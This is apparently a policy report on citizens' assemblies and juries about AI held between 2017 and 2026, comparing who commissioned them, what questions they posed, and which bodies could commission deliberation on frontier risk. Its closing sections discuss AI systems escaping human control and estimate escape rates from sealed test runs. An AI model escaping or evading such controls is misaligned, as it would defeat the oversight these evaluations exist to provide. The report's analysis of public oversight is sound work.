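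An exercise counts if it took place between 2017 and 2026, had AI or automated decisions as its main subject, and gave ordinary residents, not experts or interest groups, at least a day to learn about the subject and discuss it together. Several groups with the same question count as one exercise, and any follow-up meeting counts as part of it.

In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, held an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. The members chose the issues themselves, according to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In spring 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 29 residents how its administration should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Soon afterwards, 78 residents of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia advised their parliament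 on AI and old age, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*.

| Year | Place | Commissioner | Funder | Type of remit | Question | Frontier risk in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Montpellier | CNIL | Probably the CNIL, with help from the city | Statutory: data and digital ethics | Algorithms in health, recruitment, online content and university places | No |
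| 2018 | England and Wales | RSA | DeepMind | Charter | Conditions, if any, for automated decisions | No |
| 2019 | Coventry and Manchester | ICO and a patient-safety research centre | The same two bodies | Statutory: data; research: health | Accuracy against explanation in AI decisions | No |
| 2023 | Australia | University of Wollongong researchers | National health research council | Research grant | When, if ever, to use AI in diagnosis | No |
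| 2023 | London | Connected by Data | Mainly Mozilla | The non-profit's own purposes | How to govern AI | Possible, not named |
| 2023–24 | Montpellier | Metropolitan authority | Probably the authority | Local government | What kind of AI would serve residents and the area | No |
| 2024 | Belgium | Foreign ministry | Probably the ministry | Foreign and EU affairs | AI's development, risks and opportunities in Europe | Possible, not named |
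| 2025 | Liverpool City Region | Civic Data Cooperative | Combined Authority | University project | Trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation | No |
| 2025 | French-speaking Switzerland | EPFL AI Center | The centre and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a foundation | University mission | Issues that members chose | Possible, not named |
| 2026 | Snohomish County | County government | Unclear | Local government | AI in the county administration | No |
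| 2026 | North Rhine-Westphalia | State parliament | Probably the parliament | Legislature | How AI can support people in old age | No |

Only two of the 11 commissioners, the CNIL and the partnership behind the British juries of 2019, worked mainly on data, health, policing or equality. The list includes no police force or equality regulator. Counting by funder raises the figure to three, because Australia's health research council paid for the Wollongong jury. Such bodies therefore did not commission most of the exercises on this list.

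The result depends partly on what counts as a duty. Almost every public authority has some duty concerning data, health, policing or equality. If any such duty is enough, all six regulators, governments and parliaments on the list qualify, and they form a majority. But the claim then means little more than that public authorities commissioned most of the exercises.

It also depends on whether the list includes exercises about data. Official health bodies in England held at least five of these: the NHS AI Lab's dialogue, the National Data Guardian's dialogue on public benefit, the juries on pandemic data, NHS England's workshops on commercial principles, and its national deliberations from 2024. Charities, researchers and a council held at least five more: the *Foundations of Fairness* juries, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, Camden's panels, the British panel on national security data, and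 the one-day jury that Kennedy and colleagues ran in 2019.

| Exercises included | Commissioned by a data, health, policing or equality body | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 in the list | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| The 11, if Liverpool's data cooperative and the Australian health researchers qualify | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| The 11 and the five English health data exercises | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| The 11 and all ten data exercises | 7 of 21 | 33% |
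| The 11 and the five English health data exercises, if Liverpool and the Australians qualify | 9 of 16 | 56% |

Only the last version produces a majority. It depends on a generous definition of a data or health body, and it excludes every data exercise that charities, researchers and the council held.

Some other exercises nearly meet the rules, but none had a commissioner of the relevant kind, so including them would lower the share. California's state government invited all residents in May 2026 to comment online on AI and jobs, with live discussions for some of them later (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). A European Commission panel of about 150 people discussed AI as one of many threats to democracy, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* describes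 a 2023 online project on AI governance in which participants voted on 389 statements about what should be on the agenda. The Data and AI Exchange, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, clearly falls outside the rules because its members were stakeholders.

Britain accounts for much of these figures, partly because English-language sources are easier to find. It held four of the 11 exercises on the main list, and 14 of the 21 once the data exercises are included. Adding just the five English health data exercises raises the share from data and health bodies from 18% to 44%. The impression that these bodies lead the field may therefore come largely from one country with a national health service and a long-running argument over patient records. The main list contains no exercises from Asia, Africa or Latin America.

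### Which questions left room for frontier risk

None of the 11 questions mentioned frontier risk. Three, from Connected by Data, the Belgian foreign ministry and the EPFL AI Center, were broad enough to include it.

All three date from November 2023 or later. Four other exercises have taken place since then, in Montpellier, Liverpool, Snohomish County and North Rhine-Westphalia, all on AI in local life or public services. Their commissioners were a metropolitan authority, a regional data project, a county and a state parliament, each concerned with one area and its services. If the three broad questions had been distributed at random among these seven exercises, the chance of this exact division would be one in 35. That figure overstates the strength of the pattern, because it is easy to find categories that fit seven cases after looking at them.

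The commissioner seems to affect how broad the question is, but even a broad question did not lead participants to make frontier risk a main subject. The Swiss assembly is the best example because its members had so much freedom. Before it met, the organisers surveyed 734 people and found that 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 65% for privacy and 50% for biased decisions. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and the questionnaire suggested the risks to respondents. Even so, the figures suggest that people worry about more than familiar harms.

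The 40 members identified eight groups of issues and reduced them to five: the state's role, access and education, work, the traceability of AI content, and responsible practices. The organisers had asked for practical proposals to society and to politicians, and none of the members' 20 proposals deals directly with AI escaping human control. But the members still held the concern as a principle at the end of the four days, and in a general message at the front of the report they called for "limiting the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems". People may find it easy to discuss loss of control in general but much harder to say what a Swiss federal office should do about it.

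The Swiss results also reflect the commissioner's field. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI projects, and spoke again the next day. Members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among the possible recipients. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone steered them. But a jury that had spent its first day with a data regulator's lawyers would probably not have thought of research funding.

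### Comparing the commissioners

Montpellier and Snohomish County are both local governments, but European data protection law applies only to Montpellier. Even so, residents in both places wanted humans to take responsibility for decisions about residents, independent checks on AI systems, trials before wider use, and training for staff. One expert who spoke in Snohomish said residents asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit. Mehr Demokratie says it wrote its account of the assembly with AI help, so the details need some caution, but the overlap is broad. This overlap suggests that local governments ask about the AI they use themselves, whatever their statutes require.

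The RSA and the ICO gave their jurors almost the same cases, although only the ICO had a statutory duty. The two data regulators, the ICO and the CNIL, differed more, but the guidance pending in Britain could explain that just as well as the CNIL's wider duty could.

The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia asked how AI might help people live independently in old age. Participants recommended a chatbot for questions about long-term care and the widespread use of robots in nursing homes. The question was mainly about benefits, so it does not fit the usual picture of AI deliberations as focused on privacy and bias. Limited powers do not explain the narrow focus, because the parliament could have chosen almost any subject.

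The European Commission's citizen panels are the clearest evidence for the pending-decision explanation. Between December 2022 and May 2025 the Commission held six, on food waste, virtual worlds, learning abroad, energy efficiency, hatred in society and the EU budget, according to Petit and Oleart. No change in the Commission's powers accounts for these shifts in subject. The Commission chose subjects from within its remit according to its current business.

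The evidence on funders is mixed. Sciencewise supported both the 2010 dialogue on geoengineering and the NHS AI Lab's dialogue on health data, and each partner asked about its own field. That counts against the funder setting the agenda, but Sciencewise exists to help public bodies consult people, so it has no cause to promote. A grant for a stated purpose can restrict the agenda more, as it did for the Wollongong jury, whereas the EPFL AI Center used its own money and a foundation's and let members choose.

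Documents or testimony link the question to an official duty in only three of the 11 cases: the CNIL's citizens' day, the ICO's juries and Montpellier's convention. California, which is outside the list, is a fourth example, though the instruction there concerns how the answers are used. In an order issued on 21 May 2026, the governor told state departments to use the public's findings on AI "to the extent practicable". The order and the consultation both deal with workforce disruption and probably came from the same policy plan.

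### Before and after 2023

Only three of the 11 exercises took place before 2023, and all three focused on automated systems that sort or judge individuals. The later ones covered much more. Belgian members discussed foreign monopolies, Montpellier's residents discussed carbon footprints, and Swiss participants wanted a label for human-made work. "Privacy and bias" is therefore a fair description of the early exercises and the British data exercises, but a poor one of most deliberations since 2023.

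The three broad questions partly fit the date explanation, since none came earlier. But no commissioner named frontier risk, even after the 2023 summit.

The commissioners changed at the same time as well. Two of the three early exercises involved data regulators, and none of the later ones did. The list therefore doesn't show whether a data regulator would have asked a much broader question in 2025, or a foreign ministry a narrow one in 2018. The best evidence would come from a single commissioner that ran deliberations both before and after 2023. Camden comes closest, because its second panel, about a year after the first, considered AI systems as well as data. The council's powers had not changed, so growing interest in AI is more likely to explain the wider scope, but the panel still discussed only the council's own systems.

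### Bodies that already had a decision to make

A comparison of deliberations can mislead if the same event leads a body both to hold one and to choose its subject. Suppose five of 20 data regulators have to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. Those five hold juries about explanations, and the other 15 hold none. Every regulator's jury is then about explanations, which could be mistaken for a strong effect of remit because there is no information about what the other 15 would have asked.

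In Snohomish County, press reports about the use of ChatGPT in local government had raised questions about transparency and oversight. The organisers say this coverage prompted an assembly on the subject. The reports therefore gave the county both a reason to consult people and a topic. The ICO likewise had the task of writing guidance before it decided to recruit jurors.

Experience with the method may also affect which bodies appear in the list. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* reports that health policymakers increasingly use juries for difficult ethical questions, including genetic testing, screening and the use of patients' data. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* notes that the research group behind the British juries of 2019 had already organised three on sharing health data. A health body that wants public advice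 on AI can therefore ask people who have run juries before, while a defence ministry with equally good questions may have no staff who have done so.

One way to avoid this problem is to look for cases where politicians decided to hold a deliberation before they chose its subject. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the Christian Democrats and the Greens agreed after the 2022 election to try out two citizens' assemblies "on selected topics". No decision about AI prompted the agreement. The parliament eventually chose care in old age, but this is little evidence of how remit affects the choice of subject, because almost any subject would have fitted the parliament's powers.

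Brussels provides a better test because its series of citizens' assemblies on climate existed before anyone chose digital technology as a subject. The region held the assemblies regularly with its environment agency. It planned to devote the fourth, with about 65 residents in autumn 2026, to responsible and sustainable digital technology, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026). The subject took on the series' usual concerns, such as the energy and raw materials that digital services need. This suggests that a commissioner's field affects the question even when no pending decision about technology prompted the exercise. However, this is only one case, and it concerns digital technology in general.

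### What a systematic study looks like

Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a different characteristic of commissioners, the political party in charge, with far more data. In *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, they examined 226 European mini-publics from 1979 to 2021, taken from an OECD database, and identified the largest governing party at the level of government that commissioned each one. They compared the parties' use of mini-publics over time and tested whether the designs differed between parties by more than chance would explain.

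Parties across the political spectrum commissioned mini-publics. Social Democrats led the government in 95 cases, Christian Democrats in 69, Liberals in 37, Conservatives in 15, and Greens or other new-left parties in 10. Social Democrats dominated in Denmark and Christian Democrats in Austria, while the two were almost equal in Germany.

The parties differed more in the formats they chose. Under Social Democrats, 80% of mini-publics used longer formats meant to produce detailed recommendations. Under Christian Democrats, 45% did, and more than half used shorter formats meant mainly to collect opinions.

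These results have other possible explanations. The totals do not adjust for how many governments each party led, and a party that runs more cities will tend to hold more assemblies. The difference in design may also be partly national. Austria mostly used citizens' councils, a short format with about 15 people, and Christian Democrats governed in most of the Austrian cases, so Austrian habit could explain a good part of the apparent Christian Democratic preference. Ramis-Moyano and colleagues themselves suggest that national customs and the people who promote a particular method may matter more than ideology in the spread of mini-publics.

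A comparable study of AI would need to record each commissioner's legal duties, its funder, any pending decision and the exact question. Ideally, the people classifying the questions would not know who asked them. The OECD database would not be enough, because it leaves out exercises by charities, universities and companies. The researchers would also need a list of bodies that could have held a deliberation on AI but did not. Ramis-Moyano and colleagues warn against concluding much from their 15 Conservative cases, and the main list of AI exercises has only 11.

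### Separating remit from ease of discussion

Most of the AI exercises do not show whether frontier AI goes undiscussed because the remit is narrow or because remote risks are hard to discuss, since either could produce the same silence. The two explanations predict different results when the question is broad, or when organisers provide good material on frontier risk.

| | No cases or speakers on frontier risk | Cases and speakers on frontier risk |
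|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | ICO juries, Montpellier convention, Snohomish County: frontier risk not among the recommendations | No example in the list |
| Broad question | Belgium and Switzerland: related concerns, but no specific proposals | No example in the list |

The Belgian and Swiss members mostly did not take up frontier risk, although their questions allowed it. This suggests that remit was not the only obstacle, and it is some evidence for the ease explanation. But neither group seems to have heard a speaker argue for taking loss of control seriously, so the choice of material could explain the result just as well. NERC's dialogues on geoengineering, where scientists did prepare the participants, count against the ease explanation.

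To separate the two explanations, a commissioner with a broad remit could recruit one group of people and divide it at random. Half would receive concrete cases and good speakers on frontier risk, and the other half would receive material of the same quality on present harms. The organisers would record the worries people raised before any briefing, and judge how specific and well argued the final recommendations were. If the frontier group did much worse, the difficulty of discussing frontier risk would look like an obstacle. If both groups did equally well, the silence on frontier risk in earlier exercises would more likely come from the questions and materials.

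Testing whether a commissioner's remit shapes the agenda would require at least two commissioners with different duties. A data regulator and a foreign ministry could start from the same broad draft question and list of speakers, and researchers could record what each removed before the first session and why. If the regulator removed frontier risk because it could not act on advice about it, and the ministry kept it, remit would have affected the agenda before the jurors met.

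None of the deliberations covered here combines a broad question with material on frontier risk, but one proposed by the political theorist Hélène Landemore would. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly on the pace of development, independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could show whether ordinary people can produce useful advice on the subject, but not how a regulator's remit would have changed the question, because no regulator would be involved.

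## Which institutions could commission deliberation on frontier risk

Landemore's proposed assembly on the pace of frontier AI has no commissioner yet. Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want it to be independent of AI laboratories and national governments, which rules out most of the bodies that could pay for it or act on its advice. Five tests help to compare the institutions that might order such an assembly, or something more modest:

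- Remit: may the body lawfully ask the public about frontier risk?
- Power: can it act on the answer itself, or only pass it on?
- Evidence: can it see what developers keep confidential, such as test results for unreleased models?
- Money: can it pay for several days of deliberation without a sponsor who has a stake in the result?
- Independence: is it free from control by laboratories, and by ministers who may already have chosen a policy?

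It is hard for an institution to pass both the second test and the last. Ministers and legislators can change the law but have policies to defend, while an independent charity can publish a report but can't make anyone act on it. No candidate passes all five tests, so it matters which weaknesses a partner could make up for.

### Who sets the limits in Britain

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or thresholds of risk. The committee says decisions about the risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from research and academic institutions.

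The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a proposal under which ministers would decide what risks to accept, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The public would be entitled to know who had set those limits and on what evidence. Neither the committee's own summary nor the society's account mentions public deliberation, but the proposal doesn't exclude it, because a citizens' assembly only gives advice and ministers would still make the decision.

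Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham wants agreement on four guardrails: human control of AI, openness from developers to governments and the public about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. The announcement does not include any plan to ask people which risks they would accept.

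For now, developers set their own acceptable level of danger, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it, according to a letter from AISI to Burnham reported by the business publication Inc. Russia. The decision about limits is therefore still open, and the OECD advises authorities to involve citizens at that stage.

### AI security institutes and their ministries

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It researches what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks, so a study of the risks people would accept would fit its work easily. AISI could also afford such a study. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*,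 an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. That implies some $80 million a year for AISI, and Česnulaitytė put the average cost of an assembly at about €1.8 million.

AISI also sees more of the evidence than any other British body, but only with the developers' consent. The Commons committee points out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. A company that disliked the direction of a citizens' assembly could co-operate less.

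AISI's main weakness is its limited independence. It is part of a ministry and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies it tests. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), were frank with Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. But they published the letter because Burnham asked them to, and a less worried prime minister might not have asked.

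AISI cannot regulate, so the ministry would have to act on a panel's advice. Ministers can propose a law, and the Cabinet Committee can settle disagreements between departments. AISI's experts would do more good as witnesses than as organisers, with a board of outsiders choosing the other speakers. AISI is drafting voluntary standards on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk, which would be a suitable subject for the panel. The first drafts are due within weeks, too soon for citizens to affect them, but the panel could advise on later versions before the Manchester summit.

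This arrangement would be harder to copy in the United States. The American centre has much less money, and President Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Emergency planners and public health agencies

Emergency planners deal with the consequences of a disaster whatever its cause. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies in their area and plan for them, and central government keeps a national risk register. The Act does not mention frontier AI, but a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals counts as an emergency even if an AI agent carries it out. The National Cyber Security Centre has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. In November 2026, an attack that Burnham believed AI had enabled forced part of the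 work and pensions ministry offline.

These bodies could ask residents which services to restore first, or how much tax they would pay for spare capacity that might never be used. A public health agency could commission a deliberation on biological misuse. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, and an agency that plans for epidemics could reasonably ask what checks people should pass before ordering synthetic DNA.

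They would bring threat assessments that most commissioners never see, and they have few commercial ties to AI laboratories. But they have almost no influence over how companies train or release models. They would also base their questions on the assumption that dangerous systems will exist. The *Foundations of Fairness* jurors similarly had to take data partnerships for granted. A jury on coping with an AI disaster could easily conclude that the country needs more generators without discussing whether it should run the risk.

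### Parliaments

In the autumn of 2026 two Westminster committees published reports on AI, each closely tied to the committee's duties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The business and science committee's report covers loss of control, containment and powers to stop development. Neither report is a deliberation, but together they show how a remit shapes an agenda, since the parliament, year and technology were the same.

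A parliament can therefore ask about frontier risk if the right committee leads. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, representatives of four large developers answered them the same day, and AISI and government officials followed. A citizens' assembly would need a similar range of witnesses, and the committee has shown it can get them to attend.

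Select committees can call for witnesses and documents, though they have little power over a company based in California. They are more independent of ministers than a ministry is, even though seven of this committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. They also have less money, and the Commons needed help from charities to pay for Climate Assembly UK. The government has two months to respond to a committee's report, but it can reject every recommendation.

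### The European Commission and its AI Office

On paper, the European Commission has the most power of any public body that could commission a deliberation on frontier risk. The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the code of practice that explains those duties covers loss of control and help with biological weapons. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine its developer. A panel's advice on acceptable risk could go directly into the next revision of the code.

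The Commission also has the money, and its six recent citizen panels have given it experience.

The objections are about independence. The Commission wants Europe to catch up in AI as well as regulate it, so it might ask a panel only how to develop the technology, as it did with virtual worlds. Large companies also lobby it heavily. The law requires officials to protect the trade secrets they collect, so the AI Office could read a developer's test results but could seldom show them to a panel. It would need someone the panel trusts to confirm that its summary of the results is fair.

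### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, first met in Geneva in July 2026. It brings governments and other interested groups together to discuss non-military AI, and it makes no binding rules. The UN could commission deliberations on nearly every frontier risk except weapons, and include people in countries with no AI developer or regulator. But it is short of money and cannot inspect models.

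Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give ordinary people a part in these meetings. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Connected by Data is the campaign's interim secretariat, and supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, the firm that helped run the Belgian panel. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting and published practical recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of July. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

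An organisation for this kind of deliberation already exists. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a standing global assembly that was then being set up, with climate as its first subject. If the assembly took up AI, the UN would not have to build a recruitment network from nothing.

But governments run the UN, and those with the most influence over frontier AI have the least reason to invite outside advice. Trump, for example, has dismissed international guardrails. A citizens' track that reported to the Dialogue would mostly reach governments that lack the power to act, and the few that have it do not want to use it.

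### Laboratories and foundations

AI companies have the most complete evidence about their own models, plenty of money, and the ability to change a product within weeks. They also have experience consulting the public. Landemore recalls in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and that this model gave less biased answers than Anthropic's standard model in some areas. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups, and two later forums dealt with chatbots.

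These exercises were about how a product should behave or what its users hoped to get from it, and a company gains from the answers. It would gain much less from hearing that it should not build its next model, particularly if its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since its record stock market debut in November 2026. Even on behaviour, the companies have mostly kept the decision to themselves. A small team at Anthropic, with some outside experts, produced the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) objects that a small group behind closed doors often sets such rules. She is associate director of the Stanford laboratory that worked on Meta's forums, so she knows public deliberation well and has a professional interest in it.

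AI companies may also fund the people who would advise on any deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, and that AI laboratories now fund some of it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should design a different system of rules for AI, because a designer tied to the industry could not restrain powerful companies. An independent designer can write rules without a conflict of interest, but needs a government, a large customer or the companies themselves to make them binding.

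A foundation is better placed to fund a deliberation than to commission one. It could fund a parliamentary committee and let the members, who have to answer for the result, choose the question and the witnesses. If the foundation already has a strong view on frontier risk, as several large donors in the field do, a second funder with a different view would make the deliberation easier to trust.

### Proposals for a new commissioner

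Some authors have given up on existing institutions and designed new ones. Landemore and Tang start from a race that no competitor can quit on its own, because each laboratory fears that its rivals will overtake it, and the two leading governments, in Washington and Beijing, fear each other. They compare this to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one can leave and catch a hare.

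An invented example shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each laboratory, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the others do, and waiting while others race is worth nothing. A laboratory should wait if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that everyone else will, because 30% of 10 is 3. Nobody has to force it, but it needs some assurance that its rivals will wait too. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to verify what laboratories do and a witness every side believes. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both sides.

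Their argument depends on the figures. If a laboratory believes that a lead would be worth 12 while the others wait, it will race even when it is certain that they will keep their word, so a trusted witness makes no difference. Some people in the industry talk about advanced AI as that kind of prize. An assembly might still make a slowdown politically easier, but it would do so more by influencing voters and governments than by building trust between competitors.

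A month earlier Landemore had proposed a different route with much more help from the companies. The idea of a global assembly on AI was not new, since Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for choosing citizens by lot. What changed was her view of the time available. Her new plan has three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft statement within months.
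2. Participants from many countries discuss and revise the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a final global assembly convened by the UN.

Landemore admits that the first tier has serious faults. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, and she cites a comparison of 25 models with a survey of 88 countries, in which the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Summaries by such models could omit the disagreements that a global consultation ought to find. She expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gains authority as people cite it. The Declaration took decades to gain that authority, which is a problem for a plan that assumes time is short.

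*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller scheme that uses federal contracts as leverage. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions (documents that set out the values a company trains its model to follow) from drafts by laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of the three. No law would force companies to do so, but few would give up the business, and other large customers might ask for the same standard.

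Frazier's proposal answers the question of power most clearly of all the proposals, but it covers only part of frontier risk. A company could sell the government a well-behaved model while using a far more capable one inside its own laboratory, over which the council would have no say. Experts in government and industry would also compile the briefing, so the companies would help frame the choice between constitutions that some of them had written.

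Connected by Data has suggested a separate body to commission deliberations on AI. In almost every case so far, whoever has a decision to make also chooses the question, and a separate commissioner would address this. It could take up a subject before any regulator had a duty to deal with it, run the same question in several countries, and build up staff who know how to brief people on the technology. But it would start with no powers. To pass the second test, it would need ministries, parliaments or the UN to agree in advance to reply to advice they had not asked for.

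### The case for starting locally

Supporters of local deliberation include Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote the OECD's principles, and Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of The Data Tank, a Brussels non-profit that supports the Citizens' Track. A good argument for it is that local bodies have real decisions to make. A council that holds an assembly on whether to buy AI agents can itself sign or refuse the contract, whereas a global assembly can only appeal to others to act. Local assemblies are also cheap enough to repeat, so organisers can learn from their mistakes. Participants may also grasp a national question more quickly later.

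Local governments have some control over frontier AI. Companies train and run the largest models in data centres that need land, water and electricity, and Frazier notes that public opposition to these buildings is growing. A county that decides on planning permission has more direct power over a developer's plans than most national regulators do. But it must usually give planning reasons for its decision. If it followed residents' advice to refuse permission because the models might escape human control, a court would probably overturn the refusal, but a refusal based on noise or water supply might survive an appeal.

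Local deliberation therefore suits some parts of the problem better than others. Montpellier's residents wrote good rules for their own public services but barely addressed other parts of the problem. More assemblies like this would only produce more sets of local rules, unless somebody collected the results and put the common concerns to a body with wider powers.

### Secrecy, speed, difficulty and power

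The most important facts about frontier AI are often confidential. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Some of what evaluators learn is also dangerous to publish, such as how a model found a flaw in widely used software. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this and proposes dividing the work between specialists and citizens. Under its proposal, specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and restricted information. Citizens would say what society values and how much risk it will accept, and afterwards review whether institutions behaved legitimately.

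The division works if people can set limits without seeing the secret material, and to a large extent they can. NERC's participants set conditions for geoengineering research before anyone had carried it out. An assembly could likewise say that a developer must stop if tests show a certain result, without knowing whether any current model has produced it. But the members would need to trust whoever reads the tests, so the secrecy objection is a reason to pair an assembly with independent inspectors.

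Speed is a harder problem. AISI thinks progress could accelerate in 2027. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay to his company's next model "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Most assemblies would need about that long just to send out invitations.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that assemblies can move faster than elected legislatures on complex issues, citing the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020. That convention took about nine months, which is quick for a parliament but slow compared with AI development. The paper's suggestion of a standing assembly is more useful, because members would already know the subject when a decision was needed. The approach in the essay on the forum would also allow quick decisions, because citizens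 would discuss and set limits on emergency action beforehand and officials could then act at once within them.

Amodei has also urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use their latest models to train new ones. If Congress passed such a rule, a standing assembly would have enough time to deliberate, since the Korean panel on nuclear reactors needed only about five weeks.

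The British dialogues on geoengineering suggest that people can handle an unfamiliar and uncertain technology if scientists prepare them well. AISI's letter may even be a good starting point, since it is openly "highly uncertain", and citizens need to hear that from experts. Nobody has yet tried this with frontier AI, where the experts disagree about whether the central danger exists. An organiser would have to let members hear both a researcher who expects systems to escape control and one who thinks the idea is confused. If the members remained divided, the commissioner should report the division.

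Lack of power is the objection that deliberation can do least about. The Commons committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's reach. An assembly in London that told those companies to stop would waste its members' time, which good practice is meant above all to prevent. Britain can still decide what companies may release, sell or test on its territory, what its government buys, and what its ministers ask for at a summit they are hosting. A commissioner can avoid disappointing people by asking an assembly about one of these decisions.

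### A question that one committee could ask

The business and science committee could put this question to a citizens' assembly in 2027: "Under what conditions, if any, should British law allow the release of an AI system when independent evaluators cannot rule out that it could escape human control?"

The committee would need no new law, because the House of Commons appoints it to examine the policy of the business and science ministry. It has already reported the lack of thresholds for AI risk as a fault in that policy. The words "if any" would let members reject such releases altogether, as the Australian jurors could reject AI in diagnosis. The question leaves out what companies may build in California because neither the committee nor the government could act on the answer.

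Most of the argument would be about what it means to rule something out. Suppose evaluators run a model 3,000 times in a sealed test environment and it never escapes. If its true escape rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about one in 1,000. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model escapes in fewer than about one run in 1,000. In general, the upper limit on the escape rate at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of runs without an escape.

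Once a model is in use and runs a million times a day, even an escape rate just under one in 1,000 could mean nearly 1,000 escapes daily, though perhaps most would be harmless.

| Clean test runs | Highest escape rate the tests leave open | Possible escapes in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

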